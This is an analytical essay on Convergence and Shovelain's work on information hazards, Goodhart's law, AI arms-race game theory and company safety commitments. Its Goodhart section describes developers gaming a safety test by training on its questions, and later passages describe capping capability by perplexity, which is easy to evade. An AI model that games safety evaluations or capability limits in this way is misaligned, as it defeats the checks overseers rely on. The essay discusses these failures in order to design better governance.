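Every option except full publication involves some secrecy, and the case against secrecy is strong. Nonlinear's summaries list several drawbacks. Researchers who can't read each other's work make slower progress, and workers who know only their own part may not see what the whole project is for. Funders and talented people stay away from a field that looks empty. Outsiders can't point out mistakes, so bad ideas survive. One essay in the collection argues that secret projects also become corrupt and wasteful over time, because their leaders never have to justify decisions to anyone outside. It favors using secrecy only rarely and for short periods.

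Corey Wood, the intern who did Nonlinear's research, noticed that the essay has no examples and asked why private companies don't fail in the same way, since they rarely publish how they develop products. A colleague suggested that the need to make a profit keeps companies honest about results, while success is harder to measure in government. The argument is more convincing for a permanent secret programme than for an engineer who waits three months for a software update.

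Secrecy can also backfire through the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. It's hard to know how often this happens, because successful attempts go unnoticed and articles on the effect keep citing the same ten or so famous cases. Wood thought the effect was unlikely to matter when people control information from the start and so have nothing to censor later.

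Many criminals aren't very capable, and may pick up from the news a dangerous idea they would never have had. This weakens another argument for openness, that a capable enemy will find the idea anyway. People could have poisoned Tylenol capsules years before anyone did, and a number of cases followed once the idea got publicity. Publication is also much harder to reverse than silence. These points favour waiting when in doubt, though the person waiting should ask a few trusted people to check the reasoning. A commenter on *Informational hazards and the cost-effectiveness of open discussion of catastrophic risks* wrote that there are many useful actions between never mentioning an idea again and publicizing it widely.

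### How cautious to be

Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson worried that researchers would treat avoiding harm like compliance training, a chore that gets in the way of real work. They argue that it is part of achieving one's own goals, because someone who wants to lower existential risk and accidentally raises it has failed by their own standard.

The June 2020 post therefore recommends what it calls the "pure EV approach", where EV is expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A person puts a sensible amount of effort into estimating an action's expected value and looks for ways to raise that value, for instance by reducing or monitoring the risks. They then take the best version of the action if its expected value is positive. This approach gives caution no extra weight, so preventing a harm of 10 is worth as much as producing a benefit of 10.

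The approach needs a correction for the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can act alone. Suppose five laboratories make the same discovery, publishing it would do harm, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding it's safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Each laboratory may have reasoned carefully, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Laboratories can reduce the problem by consulting each other before publishing, or by publishing only when the benefits look clearly larger than the risks.

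The correction is hard to apply when people don't know who else has made the discovery, and it leaves the original estimate to the person who most wants to publish. A fixed rule, such as always telling the manufacturer first, will sometimes lead to a worse decision than a perfect calculation would, but it's harder to bend. The pure EV approach can justify adopting such a rule, but it works less well for deciding each case afresh.

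### What happens when people repeat an idea

A harmless idea can become harmful as it spreads, because people change ideas as they pass them on, and the versions that spread best aren't necessarily the most accurate or beneficial. Aird and Shovelain call this a memetic downside risk, after "memes", ideas that people copy from one another. The term covers false ideas as well as true ones, while Bostrom's definition of information hazards covers only true information.

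Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson name eight directions in which ideas tend to drift. Copying errors add noise. Simpler versions take less effort to pass on, and memorable ones are easier to repeat. Versions that stand out, perhaps because they make people angry, get more attention. People also repeat ideas that make them look clever or well connected, ideas with exaggerated benefits, and ideas that are actually useful. An idea that gives one competitor an advantage can start an arms race. For example, when a marketing agency finds a new method, its rivals have to match it. Their other example is a car that also displays wealth, which makes the neighbours want a new one sooner than they need it.

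These illustrations aren't evidence, because Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson don't follow any idea through a series of retellings or measure how often each kind of drift occurs. The eight directions also cover so much that almost any change would fit one. Nonlinear gave the 2020 post on the subject a priority of only 3, for adding some nuance.

The practical advice is still sensible. An author can choose words that attract the right readers, and can first share the idea with people who will understand it and repeat it carefully. Caveats can get lost when people simplify a claim or repeat it inaccurately. If each person who passes on a claim keeps its caveat 70% of the time, only 24% of versions still have it after four retellings. So the engineer should write "Update model X," which is shorter and needs no caveat, instead of writing that electronic locks are unsafe and then adding that this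 applies to one model.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Sharing information with a few people requires judging whom to trust. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and Shovelain, 2020) offers a general framework for this, called BIP. The framework also applies to grants, training, jobs and political support. An actor may be a person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole.

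Benevolence is how well an actor's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Intelligence covers the knowledge and mental abilities that help an actor make and carry out plans. Power covers everything else that helps, such as money, charm or an army. Two people who sincerely want to help future generations are equally benevolent even if one works on existential risk and the other campaigns against nuclear power. If the campaign is a mistake, the campaigner lacks intelligence in this sense, perhaps because of bad information.

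More benevolence is almost always good, and it matters most in actors who are already intelligent and powerful. More intelligence is good only above some threshold of benevolence, because it also helps malicious actors. More power is good only with enough of both, because it lets a well-meaning person with a bad plan carry it out faster, while more intelligence might reveal the mistake. It isn't clear where these thresholds are, and they probably depend on the kind of help. For example, it may be safe to teach a merely selfish government about global priorities but not about biotechnology.

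A simple formula, which isn't in the post, reproduces most of this. Let *b* be benevolence, from −1 to 1, *i* intelligence, *p* power, and *m* the accidental harm per unit of power. Let the value of an actor's actions be *p*(*b·i* − *m*). Suppose two actors with *p* = 10 and *m* = 2 take a planning course that raises *i* from 1 to 3. The course raises the value of the well-meaning actor's actions (*b* = 1) by 20, from −10 to +10, and lowers the value of the malicious actor's (*b* = −1) by 20, from −30 to −50. If the well-meaning actor had received twice the power instead of the course, the value would have fallen from −10 to −20.

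The formula also reveals a problem with the post's rule, one of nine, that below the threshold, extra power tends to be more harmful the more intelligent the actor is. This is true of a malicious actor, but a well-meaning, misguided actor is also below the threshold and gets less dangerous as their plans improve.

Aird and Shovelain conclude that if benevolence, intelligence and power were equally easy to increase, increasing benevolence would be the most reliably valuable, followed by intelligence and then power. They probably aren't equally easy to increase. A reader, Marisa Jurczyk, suspected that benevolence is the hardest. Aird replied that each variable has many parts, and that it's probably easier to teach someone specific facts about existential risk than to improve their critical thinking in general. He wanted people to use BIP together with estimates of how tractable and neglected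 a change is. The ranking is therefore mainly a guide to which kind of help is least likely to backfire, and it isn't enough on its own to decide where to spend money.

### Who counts as benevolent, and for how long

The framework depends on judging benevolence, which people can fake. Aird and Shovelain suggest that funders of scholarships and training look for signs of altruism in cover letters and past activities. If 5% of applicants are malicious and all of them write a convincing letter, but only half of the well-meaning applicants do, screening by letter raises the malicious share to 9.5%. Past activities are harder to fake, but people can still fake them.

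In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann propose developing measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate. They are concerned with the narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic traits that some of history's worst dictators showed. They also argue that malevolent people often rise to power. If so, a funder who backs whoever is already rising will be choosing from a group with a higher proportion of malevolent people than the general population.

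An actor's benevolence can also change. EdoArad, a reader of the BIP post, pointed out that power and intelligence alter an actor's incentives and view of life, and that incentives may matter more than morality in large organisations. The change can be for the better. For example, EdoArad said economic growth may have made people less violent. Aird agreed and counted incentives as part of benevolence, though he admitted they didn't fit cleanly.

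The formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose an actor with *i* = 3 starts out fully benevolent but loses 1/60 of a point of benevolence for each unit of power. With *m* still at 2, their value is *p* − *p*²/20. It peaks at 10 units of power, falls to zero at 20, and is −15 at 30, even though the actor is still half as benevolent as at the start. A funder who judged the actor only once, early on, would keep giving them power long after each added unit had started to do harm.

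Carl Shulman's comment on the post suggests a way around both problems. Some resources give more power to people who are right. A scientist who wins prestige under strict rules of reproducibility can't easily use it to promote a false result, and the charity evaluator GiveWell couldn't send most of its followers to a charity that had failed good trials. Shulman would give special weight to tools of this kind, such as science, debate and betting. Stefan Schubert described the idea more generally as building institutions that help anyone to do good, instead of picking good people and giving them power they can use for anything. Aird thought the point important enough to edit the post. It's probably the best amendment to the framework, because a funder can follow it without judging anyone's character.

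Such institutions don't remove the need to choose whom to back. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends empowering responsible actors. It also recommends security that limits what even senior executives can access, and military AI from several suppliers, so that less depends on one person or company staying benevolent. Other writers have since applied BIP to future global institutions, and added stability and scope to its three variables. Stability is a sensible addition, since a world government could long outlast the good intentions it began with.

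## How to act when developers compete

A company may know that a project increases existential risk and go ahead anyway because it expects a rival to do the same. Shovelain has worked on two simple tools for diagnosing such incentives, one for people who pursue a poor measure of what they want and another for people whose aims conflict.

### When a measure stops working

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. In *Goodhart's Law Causal Diagrams* (2022), Jeremy Gillen wrote up Shovelain's idea of drawing the relationship first, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose a government wants AI systems that behave safely after release, and it approves those that pass a safety test:

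training on the test questions → test score ← careful development → safe behaviour

Careful development improves both a system's safety test score and its behaviour, so the score predicts safety. But a higher score doesn't itself make a system safer, so a developer can raise the score without improving the behaviour. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 90% of careful developers pass but only 30% of careless ones do. Three quarters of the approved systems then come from careful developers. If the careless ones train on the test questions and also reach a 90% pass rate, that share falls to half, which is no better than if the government approved systems at random.

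In this example, the proxy and the goal share a cause. A proxy can also be a cause of the goal, as money is of happiness, but it stops working when people give up too much free time to earn more. Or it can be an effect of the goal, as the result of a test for common contaminants is an effect of water quality, but the test misses anything it doesn't cover. Gillen and Shovelain advise measuring the goal itself now and then, even if that's expensive, and tracking several proxies at once.

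Shovelain had the idea in late 2019 after a presentation on Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the four types. Regressional effects occur because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Extremal effects occur when people push the proxy so far that its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Causal effects occur when people change the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal, and adversarial effects occur when somebody with other aims games the proxy. The careless developers above produce a causal and an adversarial effect at the same time, which is easier to see in the diagram than in the list.

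Mateusz Bagiński wrote up more of Shovelain's ideas in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), which sorts failures by what people got wrong about the diagram. They may be wrong about the arrows, about how strongly or in what direction a cause acts, or about the odds for the random part. For example, doctors once advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, which had the opposite of the intended effect. Causal Goodhart effects come from wrong arrows, and extremal Goodhart effects are a special case of the second kind of mistake. A reader asked for real data, such as language models that improve on benchmarks published before their training but not on later ones. The typology covers such a case but doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

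### When everyone races

*Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* (Shovelain, 2020) discusses one reason competitors may chase a bad measure even when they all know it's bad. Moloch is a poetic name for coordination failures. The Pareto frontier is the set of situations in which nobody can improve one thing without making another worse. A smith with little iron is on the frontier if making another sword means making fewer shields.

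Shovelain's graph plots humanity's ultimate values against competitiveness. At first, progress improves both. Near the frontier they conflict, and he expects the world to slide along the frontier towards competitiveness. One reader objected that nothing in the graph explains why the world would move in that direction. Shovelain agreed, and said the direction comes from his definition of competitiveness as whatever tends to spread and survive.

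A game between two AI developers shows a related problem. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only mutual racing is off the frontier, because both developers would prefer mutual caution. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races, so both race. Both would gain from an agreement they could enforce, whereas on the frontier in Shovelain's slide somebody has to give something up.

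Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI developers face such payoffs. People can race to build AI even when racing isn't in their interest, just as chess champions could play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They would be making a mistake, and the event still wouldn't be a chess tournament. Grace compares these developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

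Adding a risk of catastrophe to the table shows how much this matters. Suppose that racing by either developer creates a 10% chance of a disaster worth −16 to both. Racing against a cautious rival is now worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual caution. Against a rival who races, racing is worth −0.7 and caution −1.6. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual caution can last if they trust each other. With these payoffs, caution becomes the better response to a cautious rival once the chance of disaster is above 5%.

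A developer in this position should be cautious if it's at least 47% sure that the other will be. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, it needs to be 91% sure. Fear of losing therefore makes verification much more important, though it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at only 1% still has a reason to race, so two developers with different beliefs about the risk may be playing different games.

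### The case for racing

Many people believe that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will shape the future. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that this country would gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and that a country only months behind might never catch up. He thought a treaty would be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

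Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share the benefits with countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy. A commission that advises the US Congress on China later recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The worry behind these proposals is reasonable, because if AI will give somebody lasting power, it matters a great deal who that is.

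Bagiński responded in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (May 2025). He wrote the post and is responsible for its outline, while many details took shape in conversations with Shovelain. Bagiński splits the case for racing into four claims:

- AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough of a lead for "complete world domination".
- It would be good if the United States got this advantage first.
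- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Racing is the best way to make American values prevail, even after other countries react.

People usually argue about the last claim and take the other three for granted. Bagiński mostly disputes the third.

### Would the winner dominate?

Bagiński points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still didn't get what it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. If modern states can't impose their will there by morally acceptable means, the United States might need an even larger advantage to impose its will on China.

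The island is a weak example because outsiders have little to gain from controlling it, as Bagiński acknowledges. It mostly shows that they are unwilling to do what control would require. His test is also harder to meet than Bostrom's, which doesn't mention whether the harm done is morally acceptable. A ruthless government might therefore dominate the world with a smaller lead than his test requires. The wars are better evidence, since the United States spent heavily on them, but disabling a rival's AI programme may be easier than changing how a country is governed.

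Advocates of racing often expect AI to speed up AI research, creating a feedback loop that turns a small lead into a huge one. In 2025, Bagiński replied that nobody knew what would start such a loop or where it would end. The doubt about what would start it is now much weaker. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

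METR also measures the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer six months ahead can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival can. If doubling took twice as long, the same lead would let it handle tasks only 1.8 times as long. Faster progress therefore makes a short lead more valuable, as Aschenbrenner expected.

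Nobody yet knows where the loop will end. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Even a strong loop in software wouldn't prove that a country could use its lead to control a nuclear power.

Bagiński also thought China was close behind, which would give the United States little time to use a lead. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose r1 model nearly matched OpenAI's o1 soon after o1's release, and a suggestion that Chinese computing capacity might equal America's by late 2026. That capacity forecast now looks too high. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of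 the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but it makes equal national capacity seem unlikely.

The best Chinese models are nevertheless only some months behind. One reason may be distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several. If the official is right, American companies that race ahead and release their models also help their rivals advance.

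### A race that nobody wins

If neither country can gain a decisive advantage, a race could stall and leave behind some useful products. Worse, both countries could make steady progress in military AI. Neither would dare to strike first, and they might compete through proxy wars, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Bagiński worries most about a proxy war that escalates, or an unreliable AI system with control over nuclear weapons.

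The United States might instead gain a lead that isn't decisive, and Bagiński asks what it would do with it. It didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to stop a rival from catching up, and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage through hacking is more plausible, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of it to deter countries from seeking AI dominance. But Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, took years of preparation and detailed intelligence, and China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran. Bagiński concludes that the race is pointless if the United States wouldn't use either option.

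That goes too far, because a lead can be useful without force. It could strengthen a country's defences or its position in negotiations, and Amodei's offer to share benefits doesn't require an attack on anybody. Bagiński is more convincing when he says that advocates of racing rarely explain how the race is supposed to end.

He recommends de-escalation, with enough transparency for each side to check that the other is keeping its commitments. As of early 2025, he had found no good evidence that China was seeking world domination through AI, but an American crash programme might lead it to start.

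### What a company can do

Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for mistakes in the company's approach to safety. In *evhub's Shortform*, he asked LessWrong users what Anthropic should do differently. Shovelain's replies probably date from around the start of 2025, since others in the thread discuss a paper that Anthropic published in December 2024.

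Shovelain thought that Anthropic probably didn't add enough to safety, compared with a world without the company, to make up for its contribution to the AI race. He said he had weighed the possible worlds by their likelihood and importance, but he gave no figures. METR's findings support the view that Anthropic is speeding AI up, but they can't show how fast other companies would have moved without it, or how much less safety work those companies would have done.

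He also suggested that Anthropic could spend 30% of its funds on safety research, which investors would hardly notice if the company presented it well. For AI companies in general, he listed events that should trigger a response, and some possible responses:

| Event | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| The company gets very big | A windfall clause, which commits it to sharing extreme profits |
| Somebody buys the company | An ethics board, or limits on the sale |
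| Its values drift | Replace the board and chief executives, move resources to safety, or shut down |
| Dangerous AGI is feasible but safe AGI isn't | Shut down, or switch to products that fall short of AGI |
| A hostile government tries to take it over | Shut down, or move to another country |

It makes sense to decide on these responses early, because a company may not want to limit itself once the money has arrived. But somebody must also have the power to carry them out. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but pressure from Microsoft and the staff soon brought him back. Shovelain's suggestions about who owns the company and whom it hires may therefore matter more than the rules.

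In November 2026, two companies made proposals of their own. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. These measures are much milder than Shovelain's shutdown rule, though Anthropic is acting without waiting for its rivals.

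OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This proposal resembles Shovelain's triggers, except that it depends on other companies agreeing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

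Perplexity is a proxy for capability, so the Goodhart diagrams apply. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay under the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable by a route that bypasses perplexity in the diagram. An agreement would need several measures, and probably direct tests of the dangerous abilities.

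It would also need to deal with companies that reserve the right to loosen their safeguards when a competitor does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that this can add risk even when the competitor's model already poses the same danger. Companies can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or how weak its safeguards are, and accidents such as bad health advice become more common as more people use unsafe models. If companies react to pessimistic guesses about each other, standards can fall even though nobody meant to lower them first.

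### Building something less dangerous

Companies could also compete to build a different kind of AI. In *Bounded AI might be viable* (March 2025), Bagiński proposes systems that are very capable in one domain but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, and that people can stop in time if something goes wrong. He says that most of the ideas are his and that Shovelain helped think them through.

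One example is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but not to persuade people or copy itself to other computers. An outside party would check each experiment before it ran. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already fits the description. Bagiński doesn't think the approach would work for automating AI safety research as a whole, because people don't yet understand that field well enough to set the limits.

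He was somewhat encouraged by the uneven abilities of language models and their small effect on the economy by early 2025. That evidence is much weaker now. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), for instance, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991. Developers may now have to deliberately remove dangerous abilities rather than rely on models lacking them.

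Bounded AI also has to be profitable. In the original game, caution becomes the best choice whatever the rival does if bounded products add more than 1 to a cautious developer's payoff. But a developer with a more general system can probably sell the same services, which would add to the payoff from racing too. Bounded AI would then need some further advantage, such as a law that allows only bounded systems in hospitals.

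### Convergence's work on governance

Since its relaunch in 2024, Convergence has studied such choices partly through scenario planning, in its AI Clarity programme. Researchers describe several ways AI could develop and look for strategies that work in more than one of them. Elliot Mckernon's index of Convergence posts, *Convergence Analysis (org)*, dates a post on the method to March 2024, but the post isn't on Shovelain's LessWrong profile. Convergence also held the Threshold 2030 conference, where economists, AI policy experts and forecasters modelled how AI might affect the economy. The index credits the conference report to Deric Cheng, Justin Bullock, Deger Turan and Mckernon.

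Bagiński argues that anyone who finds it plausible that decisive advantage is out of reach should probably not support a race. To examine this with scenario planning, suppose that racing, compared with de-escalation, is worth 50 if the advantage is within reach and −20 if it isn't. Racing then has the higher expected value if the chance that the advantage is within reach is above about 29%. On these made-up numbers, somebody who thinks the advantage is probably out of reach, but gives it a 40% chance, should still support a race.

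*The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, addresses the other scenario. They accept the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival would then have a strong reason to attack before it lost. Both sides would also cut corners on safety and might lose control of their systems, and the winning country might end up ruled by a small group that no longer answered to voters. If these dangers turn the 50 into a negative number, racing is a mistake in both scenarios, so nobody has to estimate the odds.

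Convergence's case against racing therefore depends at least as much on Katzke and Futerman's report, which Shovelain didn't co-write, as on the post he helped with. The verified de-escalation that Convergence recommended in 2025 would need governments to take part, but the pacing proposals of November 2026 come only from American companies. Katzke and Futerman's assumption about governments could also be wrong. If Chinese leaders doubt that AI confers such an advantage, they have less reason to attack but also less reason to race.
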